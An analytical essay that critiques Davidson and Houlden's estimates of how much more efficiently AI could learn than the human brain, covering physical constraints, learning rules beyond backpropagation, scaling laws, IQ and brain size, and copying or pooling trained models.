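Two of Davidson and Houlden's factors concern how the brain learns. Physical constraints (3 to 100X) cover methods that living tissue can't carry out, and fundamental algorithm improvements (3 to 30X) cover better methods that evolution never found. Davidson and Houlden name three physical constraints: signals travel slowly through the three-dimensional brain, separate parts of the brain can't use the same connection strengths, and each connection changes only in response to what happens near it. Energy supply, the size of the skull and the timetable of childhood also restrict the brain. The estimate should include only the effect of these constraints on how much the brain learns from each operation, not on how many operations it performs.

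### Energy, speed and size

The brain runs on about 20 watts. Each time a neuron fires, ions flow across its membrane, and the cell uses energy to pump them back. Neurons can fire up to about 1,000 times a second, but Carlsmith assumes an average of only 0.1 to 1. If every neuron fired 100 times a second, the brain would perform at least 100 times as many operations and need at least 100 times as much energy for signalling. More energy would therefore allow more operations, but it would not by itself increase what the brain learns from each one. Sparse firing may even be an efficient way to compute.

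The brain's slow signals are harder to classify. Jacob Cannell, an engineer, examines them in his LessWrong essay *Brain Efficiency*. The fastest nerve signals travel at about 100 metres per second, roughly a million times slower than signals in a chip. But neurons also fire about a million times less often than a chip's clock ticks, so a signal can travel about 10 centimetres between firings in the brain or between ticks in a chip. Cannell thinks the brain is slow because speed takes energy. He puts the brain's power at about 10 watts, rather than 20, and calculates that a brain-like machine running a thousand times faster would need about 10 kilowatts.

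A slow machine could still waste operations if it had no time for methods that need many steps in a row. To find a name in a sorted list of a million, a computer can check the middle entry, discard half the list and repeat, which takes about 20 comparisons. A machine with time for only one step would have to make all million comparisons at once. People recognise objects in 100 milliseconds to a second, which leaves time for roughly 10 to 100 steps of 10 milliseconds each. Yudkowsky has argued that someone who could run a billion operations in sequence each second, instead of 100, could build general intelligence with fewer operations in total.

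Cannell replies in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* that a chip with 100 billion transistors wastes nearly all of them if it does one thing at a time. He adds that the most successful AI systems are highly parallel, and that transformers are in one sense shallower than the brain. This explains why developers prefer parallel methods on today's chips, but it doesn't rule out a sequential method that needs fewer operations. Neither writer estimates how many operations such a method would save.

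Wiring also restricts which neurons can communicate. Linking each of the brain's 1e11 neurons to every other would take about 1e22 connections, but the brain has at most 1e15. A program can connect any two parts of a network, although moving data around a chip also takes a lot of energy. Cannell calculates that reading all the weights of a brain-sized network from a graphics card's memory 100 times a second would take 300 kilowatts. To avoid this, developers load each weight once and apply it to many examples, then update the network after a large batch. If the batch is too large, the network learns less per operation than it would with more frequent updates. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that AI hardware has its own constraints, such as memory access, and note that evolution developed the brain's hardware and software together, which AI can't do during an explosion on existing chips.

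The skull limits how many neurons and synapses a brain can hold, and a baby's head has to pass through its mother's pelvis, so most of the brain's growth happens after birth. Heat also limits how small a brain can be, because a smaller brain using the same power would be harder to cool. Because these constraints reduce how much computation fits inside a head, the default for energy, signal speed and skull size should be 1X. Any saving from sequential methods should be counted under fundamental improvements.

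### Sleep and childhood

The brain appears to replay recent experience during sleep, which is a form of training. Even if the brain learned nothing during sleep, eliminating it would save only a third of the brain's computation, a gain of 1.5X. The factor for relevance already includes that saving.

Children go through sensitive periods, when experience shapes particular brain circuits unusually strongly. A child who can't see properly through one eye in the first few years may never develop normal vision in it, even if a surgeon later repairs the eye. AI developers deliberately do something similar when they reduce the size of each adjustment to a model as training goes on. A learner that stayed equally changeable would keep overwriting what it knew.

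A developer can keep a network flexible until it has studied the relevant subject, whereas a person's brain loses some of its flexibility before the person has chosen a profession. The network could therefore learn more per operation. But sensitive periods are clearest for basic abilities such as vision and the sounds of a language, so we can't use them to estimate how much more efficiently an adult could learn machine learning.

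Children also form many excess synapses, which the brain later prunes. Suppose a child's brain did twice as much computation as an adult's for its first ten years. Removing the extra computation would cut the total over 30 years by a quarter, a gain of 1.3X, but only if the pruned synapses had contributed nothing. Parts of the brain used for planning don't mature until a person's twenties. Cannell treats this delay as an advantage because it may have given humans about twice as long to train the cortex.

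### Using the same weights in many places

Weight sharing means using one set of connection strengths in several parts of a network. Suppose an image-recognition network cuts each picture into 200 patches. If it uses the same weights to look for edges in every patch, each picture provides 200 examples of what edges look like. In the visual cortex, neurons that respond to different parts of the scene have their own synapses and must learn separately. In the worst case, the brain would need 200 times as many pictures to learn the same thing.

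The disadvantage is smaller in practice because the eyes move several times a second, so the same neurons receive input from many parts of the scene. For language, the brain may have almost no disadvantage. A transformer in training processes every word of a passage at once, so it needs shared weights to treat them alike. A person hears words one after another through the same circuits, which has much the same effect.

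The gain from weight sharing also overlaps with the gain from correcting undertraining. If the visual cortex contains 200 copies of the same edge detector, it has 200 times as many synapses for that job as it needs, and too little data to train each copy. The Chinchilla calculation already includes the saving from replacing the brain's 1e14 synapses with a much smaller network. Adding a separate 200X for weight sharing would count much of that saving twice.

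### Learning without backpropagation

A network with many layers has to work out which of its connections caused a mistake. Nearly all modern AI systems solve this problem with backpropagation, which takes four steps:

1. The network processes an example and stores the output of every neuron.
2. The training program compares the final output with the correct answer.
3. It works backwards through the layers, using the same connection strengths in reverse, to calculate how a small change in each connection would affect the error.
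4. It adjusts every connection in the direction that reduces the error.

*The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026) reviews why the cortex probably can't use backpropagation. A synapse can respond only to signals that reach it, but backpropagation bases each change on errors calculated elsewhere in the network. Error signals would also need a return path whose strengths exactly mirrored those of the forward path. Neurons would have to store their earlier activity until the error came back, and the calculation doesn't work directly with all-or-nothing spikes.

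Researchers have looked for learning rules that a brain could follow and compared them with backpropagation. In feedback alignment, the error signal travels back through fixed random connections, and the forward connections gradually adapt until that signal becomes useful. On ImageNet, a large test of image recognition, this rule reached only about a quarter of backpropagation's accuracy.

*Scaling Laws Beyond Backpropagation* (Filipovich, Cappelli and colleagues, 2022) is the only one of these comparisons that measured learning against computation, and it found a gap with backpropagation that grows with scale. It tested direct feedback alignment, which sends the final error straight to each part of the network through random connections. The language models had 57 million to 509 million parameters and were trained on 30 billion tokens. Skipping most of the backward calculation saves about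 a third of the computation, but the models learned so much less that the saving was never worthwhile, even under the assumption that the method needed only a third as much computation as backpropagation.

The loss fell in proportion to computation raised to the power −0.071 with backpropagation and −0.040 with direct feedback alignment. Ten times as much computation therefore reduces the loss by 15 per cent with backpropagation but only 9 per cent with direct feedback alignment, which would need a roughly 60-fold increase in computation to get the same 15 per cent reduction. If the brain learned by direct feedback alignment, its disadvantage would grow with the amount of computation, so no fixed multiplier could describe it.

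Other rules come much closer to backpropagation. The table shows error rates on ImageNet from Al Mubasher and Awad's review.

| Learning rule | How it replaces the mirrored return path | Error | Error with backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight Mirror | The return connections learn to match the forward ones | 23.4% | 22.9% |
| Kolen–Pollack | Both sets of connections receive matching adjustments and grow alike | 23.9% | 22.9% |
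| Product Feedback Alignment | A product of several return connections comes to match the forward ones | 30.7 to 31.5% | 30.3% |

We can roughly convert these gaps into computation by assuming that error falls with added computation as slowly as the loss did with backpropagation in Filipovich and colleagues' experiments. Backpropagation would then reduce the computation needed by about 1.2 to 1.8X. The assumed rate comes from language models and may not apply to images, but the estimate suggests that a brain could do without exact backpropagation without losing much efficiency.

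However, all three rules still send errors back from the output through the network. Rules that use only the information available at each synapse have done well only on smaller tasks. One such rule strengthens a connection if the first neuron fires just before the second and weakens it if the order is reversed. A network of 6,400 neurons trained this way recognised 95 per cent of handwritten digits, a much easier task than ImageNet. Al Mubasher and Awad point out that today's chips suit backpropagation's large, regular calculations better than scattered local updates. Researchers have also spent decades tuning backpropagation, which may explain part of the gap in performance.

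### Local rules that approximate backpropagation

Predictive coding is a theory of how the brain might get similar results from local signals. Each layer of a network predicts the next layer's activity. During training, the program fixes the input at one end and the correct answer at the other. The neurons in between adjust their activity until the prediction errors are as small as possible. Each connection then changes according to the activity and errors of the neurons it joins.

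Innocenti, Achour and Bogacz (2026), in *On the Infinite Width and Depth Limits of Predictive Coding Networks*, proved that in simplified linear networks these changes approach those backpropagation would make as the network becomes much wider than it is deep. The relative difference shrinks in proportion to the number of layers divided by the number of neurons in each. Innocenti and colleagues also found close agreement in wide nonlinear networks, including transformers. They suggest that the brain could approximate backpropagation this way, because it has far more neurons side by side than it has layers.

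Predictive coding is advancing quickly. In *μPC* (2025), Innocenti, Achour and Buckley trained networks with up to 128 layers, though only on simple classification tasks. Later that year, *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* still described it as unknown whether the method could train a standard transformer. The 2026 experiments included transformers, but they showed close agreement between two sets of updates, which doesn't establish equal performance after a full-sized training run.

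Even a local rule that finds the same update as backpropagation can take more computation, because the neurons have to settle before the connections change. If settling took 20 rounds, and each round took as much computation as one use of backpropagation, each update would need 20 times as much. However, at Carlsmith's central estimate of 1e15 FLOP per second, a brain with 1e14 synapses performs only 10 FLOP per synapse per second, and backpropagation needs about 6 per parameter for each data point. At one data point per second, switching to backpropagation would therefore save less than 2X. For the saving to be larger, the brain would have to do more computation than Carlsmith estimates, or use only a small share of its synapses on each data point.

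The brain's learning rule may also have advantages. Innocenti and colleagues cite earlier work in which predictive coding learned with fewer updates than backpropagation and did better when examples arrived one at a time or the task kept changing, which are the conditions people have to learn under. Fewer updates don't guarantee less computation, since each may involve more settling, but learning better from a changing stream of experience would still be an advantage.

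Local rules also have advantages in speed and energy, which the estimate should leave out. *A method to automatically discover symbolic local learning rules* (2026) notes that these rules let all the layers update at the same time, reduce communication between layers and may save energy on suitable hardware.

### Cannell's case that the brain is near its limits

Cannell reaches almost the opposite conclusion from Davidson and Houlden. He argues that the brain is about as efficient as any conventional learning machine could be with 10 watts of power, a radius of 10 centimetres and about 10 billion moments of experience.

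Cannell's energy argument starts from the minimum energy needed for reliable signalling. He estimates that the brain's wiring would need about 1 watt even near the physical limit. Multiplying two numbers with roughly the precision of a good synapse takes about 100,000 charged particles, which adds another 0.1 to 1 watt across all the synapses. On these estimates, the brain's actual 10 watts is within about one order of magnitude of the minimum for a machine of its size doing the same operations. Yudkowsky had put the brain about half a million times above the thermodynamic limit. Cannell answers that closing that gap would require exotic reversible computers, which avoid erasing information.

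If Cannell is right, engineers can't build a conventional machine that performs the brain's operations with a millionth of the energy. That wouldn't show that those operations are the best ones to perform. A computer at the limit of energy efficiency can still run a bad program, and a learner could learn a great deal or very little from the same 1e24 FLOP. Cannell notes that the essay doesn't directly address software efficiency. His conclusion also takes the brain's limited experience as given, so it doesn't rule out a large gain from training on more experience than a brain gets.

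Cannell argues separately that the brain's algorithms are good, partly because brains recognise objects in very few steps. By 2021, the best AI systems could match a trained person on ImageNet with about 100 labelled examples per category. Cannell estimates that a person could look through the examples for every category in about 40 hours, so he finds no sign that the brain learns inefficiently from what it sees.

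Cannell also argues that evolution tried out designs for hundreds of millions of years and repeatedly arrived at similar solutions. Primates, elephants and whales evolved large brains separately. Humans have about 20 billion neurons in the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, and long-finned pilot whales have about 37 billion. AI researchers later arrived at neural networks too. He reasons that if a vastly better approach existed, one of these searches would probably have found it.

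This is evidence against an easily discovered improvement of many orders of magnitude. But evolution had to build every animal lineage's brain from cells with slow signals and local connections, so agreement among lineages suggests that brains are a good solution under those constraints. The physical-constraints factor covers what happens without them. AI researchers did adopt neural networks, but they trained them with backpropagation, which brains probably can't use, so evolution and AI research seem to have arrived at different learning rules.

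One commenter on Cannell's essay objected that if evolution had already made animal brains efficient, the same reasoning would have predicted that humans couldn't pull far ahead of chimpanzees. Cannell answers that human brains are enlarged primate brains with a longer training period, and that language let people accumulate knowledge across generations, a transition that happens only once. This would explain the human lead without a better learning algorithm, so the lead wouldn't be evidence that much better algorithms exist.

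Cannell concedes that the case for the brain's inefficiency is "quite strong" for tasks that are new in evolutionary terms, such as multiplying large numbers. AI research is just as recent. How far his argument applies to it depends largely on whether it is more like vision, which evolution improved for hundreds of millions of years, or long multiplication, which evolution never selected for. Researchers use old abilities such as planning and pattern recognition, but on problems that no ancestor faced.

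Cannell argues mainly against a sudden jump in software efficiency, not against a high limit on it. He says he has found potential for perhaps a few orders of magnitude of improvement in AI software, but thinks developers will need much of it just to reach powerful general AI. This improvement is relative to today's AI, so most of it belongs in the first step of the estimate, where AI catches up with human learning.

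### Blind search and the giraffe's nerve

Davidson and Houlden support their factor for fundamental improvements with the example of a giraffe nerve that runs from the brain down the long neck and back up to the voice box, close to where it started. The giraffe's short-necked ancestors had the same layout, and the detour lengthened gradually as necks got longer over generations. Evolution didn't produce the short route because it works through small changes to animals that already function, not through planned redesigns.

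The giraffe's recurrent laryngeal nerve shows that evolution can get stuck with a poor design, but not how poor the brain's learning algorithm is. The nerve's detour of a few metres does a giraffe little harm, so there was little selection pressure to remove it, whereas an animal that learned badly could starve. Other supposed mistakes have turned out to be sensible. Cannell argues, for example, that the vertebrate retina, often criticised for having its wiring in front of its light-sensitive cells, works at least as well as the reverse arrangement.

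The age of a biological trait is a better guide to how much it could be improved than any single example. Yudkowsky notes that ATP synthase, the molecular machine that supplies cells with energy, is close to 100 per cent efficient and more than 1.5 billion years old. The human abilities that make science possible are far more recent, so evolution has had much less time to refine them. Improvement is therefore likely in the parts of learning that are recent and specific to humans, but this argument provides no way to convert age into an estimate of how many times more efficiently AI could learn.

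### The length of the genome

Another argument is that AI could write far more complicated learning algorithms than the brain's, because the brain's algorithm has to be encoded in the genome, which limits it to about 1e9 bits. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each worth at most two bits, so it holds at most about 6e9 bits. Since only part of the genome affects how the brain learns, 1e9 is a reasonable round number.

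A limit on length matters only if the best algorithm is longer than the limit, and current evidence suggests that it isn't. A program of 10,000 lines with 50 characters each contains about 4e6 bits, which is enough to define and train a language model if we leave out the general-purpose software it runs on. This is 250 times shorter than the genome's limit. Developers could write much longer learning algorithms, but they have made most of their progress with short ones.

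The limit applies more strongly to knowledge than to learning algorithms. Cannell estimates that the brain's synapses store about 1e15 bits. Genes could specify at most a millionth of that directly, so a person has to learn nearly all detailed knowledge. An AI can start with more, but if it inherits what another AI learned, the gain comes from sharing, which is a separate factor. The little that genes provide may still be very valuable, and it counts as an advantage for humans. The ratio of a million compares amounts of storage, so it isn't an estimate of the gain in learning efficiency.

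### Writing knowledge in by hand

Davidson and Houlden also suggest that, at the extreme, AI could write knowledge directly into a system instead of having the system learn it. Early AI researchers worked this way, an approach now called good old-fashioned AI. A calculator, for example, has arithmetic built in, so it doesn't need the years a child spends learning it.

To get a number from this argument, an estimator must first decide how much knowledge someone could write down. The share of computation removed limits the efficiency gain, as it does with the order of training material, so replacing 90 per cent of the learning would give at most 10X. To get 30X from this source alone, programmers would have to replace about 97 per cent.

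Experience suggests that it is difficult to write knowledge into a system by hand. Programmers can write down the rules of arithmetic or chess exactly, but never managed to write adequate rules for recognising a face or translating a novel, and systems that learn overtook hand-written ones at both of those tasks. Research judgement seems closer to recognising a face. An AI might be able to write down what people couldn't, but some AI would first have to discover that knowledge. A forecast that assumes a fixed number of chips has to include the computation used for that discovery.

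### Ranges for the two factors

A range of 1 to 10X for physical constraints fits the evidence better than 3 to 100X. The low end applies if the brain approximates backpropagation well and has advantages that offset any remaining loss. The high end applies if the brain's learning rule is several times worse than the best approximations in the ImageNet comparison, and weight sharing adds some benefit not already counted under undertraining. This range is a judgement, because nobody knows which learning rule the brain uses.

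Davidson and Houlden think the true gain could exceed their upper value, but today's AI gives a reason to doubt this. Current systems already have fast signals, shared weights and backpropagation. On the baseline assumptions, ASARA has them too, yet it needs 10,000 times as much computation as a person. If those three advantages were together worth 100X, the brain would have to be a million times more efficient in other respects. That is possible, but it is 100 times the baseline gap.

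The arguments from evolution support the claim that fundamental improvements could make AI learn more efficiently than the brain, but they don't establish how much more. A range of 1 to 30X keeps Davidson and Houlden's upper value as a placeholder, and the true figure could be much higher. This factor should exclude backpropagation, which the factor for physical constraints already includes. An estimator who wants a total based only on evidence should set this factor to 1X and report separately how much a guess of 30X would raise the total.

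## Larger models and differences between people

The skull limits how large a brain can grow, but developers could train an AI model with more parameters than the brain has synapses. Davidson and Houlden don't include model size in their list of ways AI could learn more efficiently. They do include variation between humans, at 3 to 10X, and the number used to derive that factor also depends on how much a larger brain helps.

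### Larger models need less data but more computation

Larger language models learn more from each example. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) reports that a very large model needed almost 100 times fewer examples than the smallest one to reach the same loss. *Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022) found that larger models also needed fewer passes over a collection of Wikipedia articles to memorise 90 per cent of the text.

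These are gains in sample efficiency, but by the 6ND rule, computation per token grows in proportion to model size, so a model that is 1,000 times larger and needs a hundredth as many examples takes ten times as much computation to train.

The table uses Hoffmann and colleagues' fitted formula to show how much text models of other sizes would need to reach the same loss as Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters.

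| Parameters | Tokens needed | Computation compared with Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 40 trillion | 2.8X |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1X |
| 700 billion | 580 billion | 4.2X |
| 7 trillion | 420 billion | 30X |

Making Chinchilla ten times larger would cut the text it needs to match the original's performance by a factor of 2.4, but raise the computation by a factor of 4.2. Even an infinitely large model would need about 320 billion tokens. A larger model saves computation only if the original was too small for its data, as in the step from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. That saving comes from balancing size and data, which the undertraining factor already covers. The same formula implies that the brain is too large for its data, so counting both undertraining and a larger model would credit AI with gains from making the learner both smaller and larger.

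A developer with very little data for a task may still choose a huge model and accept the extra computation. This could produce a more capable AI, but it lowers training efficiency, so the estimate for model size should be 1X. The history of the brain also suggests that size isn't the main source of improvement. Human brains are about three times as large as those of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, but Yudkowsky argues in *New report*, an outline of his 2013 paper, that most of the difference between the two probably came from better software.

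### Turning IQ points into computation

Davidson and Houlden suggest that combining all the best mutations, and making more of the same kinds of changes, might raise human intelligence by more than 100 IQ points. IQ scores have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. In their rough calculation, doubling the computation in a human lifetime of learning is equivalent to about 30 points. A gain of 100 points is then equivalent to about 3.3 doublings, or 2^(100/30) ≈ 10 times as much computation.

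Nobody has doubled the computation in a human brain, but researchers have compared people whose brains differ in size. Cox, Ritchie and colleagues (*Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank*, 2019) studied 18,426 people aged 44 to 81 who had a brain scan and took at least one of four mental tests. They used the tests to estimate general intelligence, the ability that different mental tests have in common. Its correlation with brain volume was 0.276, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The average brain volume was about 1,168 cubic centimetres, with a standard deviation of 111, or 9.5 per cent of the average.

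These figures are enough to reproduce the 30 points:

1. On a logarithmic scale, a doubling of brain volume is ln 2 / 0.095, or 7.3 SD.
2. Each SD of volume goes with 0.276 SD of intelligence, so a doubling goes with 2.0 SD.
3. At 15 points per SD, that is 30 points.

The result depends heavily on the correlation. The review *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* lists estimates from 0.24 to 0.39, and Cox and colleagues also cite one of 0.19. The table shows the result for each estimate, using the same spread of brain volumes.

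| Evidence | Correlation | IQ points per doubling | Computation equal to 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier UK Biobank data, one reasoning test | 0.19 | 21 | 28X |
| Meta-analysis of about 8,000 people | 0.24 | 26 | 14X |
| Cox and colleagues | 0.276 | 30 | 10X |
| Healthy adults from the meta-analysis | 0.31 | 34 | 8X |
| Studies with better intelligence tests | 0.39 | 43 | 5X |

The logarithmic scale is also an assumption. About 95 per cent of people are within 2 SD of the average volume, and the largest brains in that group are only about 1.5 times the size of the smallest. Over such a narrow range, a logarithmic curve looks almost the same as a straight line. If the relationship were a straight line, every extra 111 cubic centimetres would add about 4 points, and a brain would need only 3.3 times the average volume to gain 100 points.

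### Whether size causes the difference

The calculation assumes that computation rises in proportion to brain volume and that the extra volume causes the higher scores. Cox and colleagues note that it is unclear whether brain size directly measures the number of neurons. They also note that men's brains are on average about 1.4 SD larger than women's. The correlation would predict a gap of about 6 IQ points, but average intelligence differs little or not at all between the sexes. Other features of the brain may compensate for size. The relationship may also be less consistent than one large sample suggests, since *Sexual dimorphism in the relationship between brain complexity, volume and general intelligence* found no significant correlation for men in two of the groups it examined.

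If brain size had a weaker effect, the multiplier would be larger. If only half of the association were causal, doubling the brain would add 15 points, and matching a gain of 100 points would take 6.7 doublings, or about 100X. If size had no effect at all, no increase in size would match the better learner, and the multiplier would be infinite. Doubts about the correlation are therefore a reason to distrust the 10X figure, but not a reason to think the true figure is lower.

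The calculation also conflicts with the one for undertraining. If the Chinchilla formula applied to the brain at one data point per second, doubling the number of synapses would lower the reducible loss by about 0.1 per cent, while doubling the brain's experience would lower it by about 18 per cent. Such a small effect of size would be hard to detect in an IQ test, so anyone who accepts 30 points per doubling of brain size should reject the highest values for undertraining. And if extra experience helps more than extra size, a person could gain more than 30 points from doubled computation by using it to learn for longer. A gain of 100 points would then correspond to less than a 10X increase in computation.

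### A hundred points above average

An IQ of 200 is 6.7 standard deviations above average. If scores follow a normal distribution, about one person in 80 billion would reach that level, and 80 billion is roughly ten times the world's population. Test designers set the scale by ranking people against each other, and they have no group of people at this level to rank. There is therefore no agreed meaning for how fast someone with an IQ of 200 would learn or what they could understand.

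The gain also depends on the starting IQ. The baseline is an expert's lifetime of learning, and experts probably have above-average IQs. If the expert starts at 130, going to 200 adds only 70 points, which is a 5X gain at 30 points per doubling.

The claim that such a person is possible depends on whether the effects of favourable gene variants add up. Suppose that 1,000 places in the genome affect intelligence equally, and that each has a better and a worse version that are equally common. People carry two copies of each, so the average person has 1,000 better versions out of 2,000, with an SD of about 22. If genes account for half of the variation in IQ, someone would need about 1,210 better versions, 210 more than average, to gain 100 points. By the same calculation, someone with all 2,000 would gain more than 470 points.

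Adding up the variants' effects probably stops being accurate somewhere before that point. Two variants that correct the same weakness may together help no more than either would alone, and several that each enlarge the brain slightly might together make birth impossible. Researchers estimate the effects of variants in people with ordinary combinations of them, so those estimates can't show where the gains would stop.

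In the Redwood Research essay *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guesses that human variation reaches its limits at about 7 to 9 SD above the median without aggressive genetic engineering. If so, a gain of 6.7 SD is just about possible. But he also gives several rates for converting computation into ability, and by most of them that gain would equal far more than 10X.

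| Basis for the rate | SD gained per OOM of computation | OOMs equal to 100 IQ points |
|---|---|---|
| Brain size and IQ | 2 to 6 | 1.1 to 3.3 |
| AlphaGo Zero's progress during training | 2 to 4 | 1.7 to 3.3 |
| AI results on exams and contests | About 1 | About 6.7 |

The last rate is based partly on exams that people also take. GPT-4 scored about 1 SD higher than GPT-3.5, with perhaps 1 to 1.5 OOMs more effective compute. Greenblatt stresses that the error bars are huge. Davidson and Houlden's 30 points per doubling equals 6.6 SD per OOM, slightly above the top of Greenblatt's range for brains, so their rate makes the multiplier small.

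The right rate depends on what the estimate is for. The second step estimates how much extra computation human-style learning would need, which favours a rate based on brains. But Davidson and Houlden then convert the total into years of AI progress, for which the rate for AI systems is more relevant. At 1 SD per OOM, an improvement worth 100 IQ points would equal almost seven years of recent progress instead of one. An estimator who prefers this rate has to convert all the factors in the same way, because using it for one factor and human lifetimes for the rest would make the total meaningless.

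### Similar brains, different results

The argument for this factor is stronger if it doesn't rely on IQ points. People with similar brains and schooling differ greatly in what they achieve, which suggests that small changes to a learning system can matter a lot. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, an article in the newsletter Astral Codex Ten, puts the difference in computation between less and more able people at under 1 OOM, based on brain size and neuron count. The brain scans suggest a much smaller difference. Squaring Cox and colleagues' correlation shows that brain volume accounts for only about 8 per cent of the variation in general intelligence.

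Differences in output can be much larger than differences in brain size. In the comments on Davidson and Houlden's LessWrong post, a reader cited a survey of AI researchers done for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress. The survey results implied that a company staffed only by top researchers would progress 6.25 times as fast as one with only median researchers. This figure is an informed guess about research output, and a researcher who gets six times as much done has not necessarily learned six times as efficiently.

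In a passage quoted in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), Katja Grace, who studies the history of AI progress, argues that we should expect people to vary however hard it is to improve a brain, so we can infer little from the variation. She accepts, though, that nearly identical brains might suggest that little engineering separates an average mind from an exceptional one. The essay calls her explanation for the variation mutational load, meaning the harmful mutations that everyone carries. If able people mainly have fewer of these, their brains show what the human design can do with fewer faults. Removing the remaining faults would help, but it would not show anyone how to design a better brain. The same essay notes that computers have taken decades to go from mediocre to outstanding human performance in many fields, which is hard to explain if only a few small changes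 separate the two.

Some of the difference in achievement has nothing to do with how well people learn. When we pick the most successful people from a large population, we also select for luck. A motivated student who studies for twice as many hours has twice as much relevant experience, which an estimator should count as more data. Early success can also lead to better colleagues and more research money. If one scientist's output grows by 15 per cent a year and an equally able scientist's by 10 per cent, the first will be producing 2.4 times as much after 20 years.

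### Separating better learning from scale

Variation between people counts as a software gain only when one person learns more than another from the same computation and data. A larger brain, a longer education or more hours of study adds computation or data, so its effect has to be deducted. The deduction for brain size is small. Cox and colleagues' correlation between brain size and intelligence implies that people 100 IQ points above average would have brains about 1.8 SD, or 19 per cent, larger than average. Dividing 10X by 1.19 leaves 8.4X for better learning.

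The evidence is compatible with anything from 1X to 10X. The low value applies if experts already have most of the advantages that ordinary human variation offers and their remaining differences come mainly from effort and circumstances. The high value assumes that a gain of 100 points is possible and that each doubling adds 30 points. This factor also overlaps with fundamental algorithm improvements, because it includes gains from learning better with the same computation.

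Researchers could measure part of this factor without using IQ or brain size by teaching a new subject to people with similar backgrounds and recording how many hours each person needs to reach the same standard. Brains do roughly the same amount of computation per hour, so if the fastest learners needed a third of the usual time, they would be about three times as efficient. This experiment would measure a downward gain and would provide no evidence about learners beyond the human range, but it would replace several assumptions about brain volume with a direct comparison of learning.

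## Copying, merging and sharing what has been learned

Even the fastest human learner can pass on knowledge only through words and demonstrations, and every student has to learn it again. An AI's knowledge lies in its parameters, which a computer can copy exactly. Developers can therefore run many copies of a trained model, pool the experience of parallel copies during training, merge separately trained models, and let models exchange internal states instead of words.

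The coordination factor in Davidson and Houlden's table (3 to 10X) covers only the exchange of internal states, and it applies to "the collective capabilities achievable by large teams". Someone who treats all four as one advantage could overestimate AI's learning efficiency by several orders of magnitude.

### Copying a trained model

If training a model takes C FLOP and the developer then runs n copies, the training computation per copy is C/n. Educating n people takes n times 1e24 FLOP, because each person has to learn everything separately.

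Davidson and Houlden assume C is 1e28 FLOP, and in one illustration they imagine 30,000 copies at the start of the explosion. Each copy's share of the training is then 3.3e23 FLOP, a third of a human lifetime of learning. Educating 30,000 people would take 3e28 FLOP, three times as much as training the model. The two amounts would be equal with 10,000 copies. Because the copies think 30 times as fast as people, they do the work of 900,000 people, which lowers the training computation per human-speed worker to 1.1e22 FLOP.

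Training ASARA takes 1e28 FLOP however many copies the company runs, so its training is still 4 OOMs less efficient than human learning. Counting copying as an efficiency gain would add 4.5 OOMs for 30,000 copies, more than the gap between ASARA and a person, even though the model would learn in the same way. The apparent gain would also grow every time the company bought more chips.

The forecast's simulation already counts copies as research labour. Davidson and Houlden also cite Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that a company with a million times more effective compute might run 1,000 times as many copies, each thinking 4 times as fast and with greater ability. In this estimate, extra copies are one of the benefits of better software, so including them among its causes as well would count them twice.

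Even the training compute per skilled worker falls by less than C/n implies. 30,000 graduates have many different specialisms, while 30,000 identical copies all know the same things. If each copy needs f FLOP of further training to specialise, the total per specialist is C/n + f. If f is 1e23 FLOP, a tenth of a human lifetime, 30,000 specialists would take 4.3e23 FLOP each, and the total per specialist would stay above 1e23 FLOP however many copies were made.

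A developer can also start a new model from a copy of the old one. Suppose this reduces the training needed for the next generation from 1e28 to 1e27 FLOP. On the same chips, the new model would be ready in a tenth of the time, which could make an explosion faster. But its abilities would still depend on 1.1e28 FLOP of training, including the old model's, and forecasters have to count all of it, just as they have to count the teacher's computation in distillation. The saving disappears if the new model's design can't use the old parameters.

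### Pooling experience from parallel copies

A developer could make ten copies of a model with roughly the abilities of an eight-year-old child and give each copy a different activity for an hour. One copy might read a book about trucks, another might watch a programme about baking, and a third might build a sandcastle in virtual reality. Could the developer then produce one model that has learned from all ten activities as well as if it had done them one after another?

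Animals provide no evidence about whether copies could learn separately and then pool what they learned. They can't split into copies and rejoin, so evolution couldn't have selected for this ability. For some subjects, copies can't fully divide the learning, because one can't learn algebra while another is still learning to count. Even if pooling worked perfectly, ten copies learning for an hour would do as much computation as one copy learning for ten hours, so the developer would save nine hours but no FLOP.

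Developers already pool experience within a single training run. This method, data-parallel training, repeats four steps:

1. The developer loads an identical copy of the model onto each group of chips.
2. Each copy processes different examples and calculates how to adjust its parameters.
3. The training program averages these adjustments across all the copies.
4. Every copy makes the averaged adjustment, so the copies are identical again.

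The batch size is the number of examples that all the copies together process in one step. An adjustment based on a single example is unreliable because it partly reflects that example's peculiarities. Averaging over more examples makes the adjustment more reliable, but once the average is accurate, further examples hardly change it. The critical batch size is roughly where this starts.

Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, trained language models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters and recorded how many steps each needed to reach a given loss. They fitted the results to a simple formula:

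steps = a + b/B

Here B is the batch size, and a and b are constants. The number of examples processed is the number of steps times B, or aB + b. Whatever the batch size, training takes at least a steps and at least b examples. Zhang and colleagues define the critical batch size as the point where training needs 20 per cent more examples than it would if increasing the batch size wasted no examples. Apart from a small correction, this is b/(5a). The values in the table follow from the formula.

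| Batch size, relative to the critical size | Computation, relative to the minimum | Steps, relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1X | 1.02X | 51X |
| 1X | 1.2X | 6X |
| 5X | 2X | 2X |
| 50X | 11X | 1.1X |

A larger batch always reduces training time but increases total computation. Below the critical size, this takes very little extra computation, but far above it the developer uses many times more computation for almost no reduction in steps.

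The critical batch size grows with the amount of training data. When Zhang and colleagues kept the data fixed, their fitted curve implied that a model ten times larger would have a critical batch only about 20 per cent larger. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* uses a formula based on their measurements, in which the critical batch is 22.91 × D^0.47 tokens and D is the total number of training tokens. A well-proportioned run of 1e24 FLOP uses about 1.8 trillion tokens, which gives a critical batch of 13 million tokens and about 137,000 steps. At one data point per second, each step would combine five months of experience.

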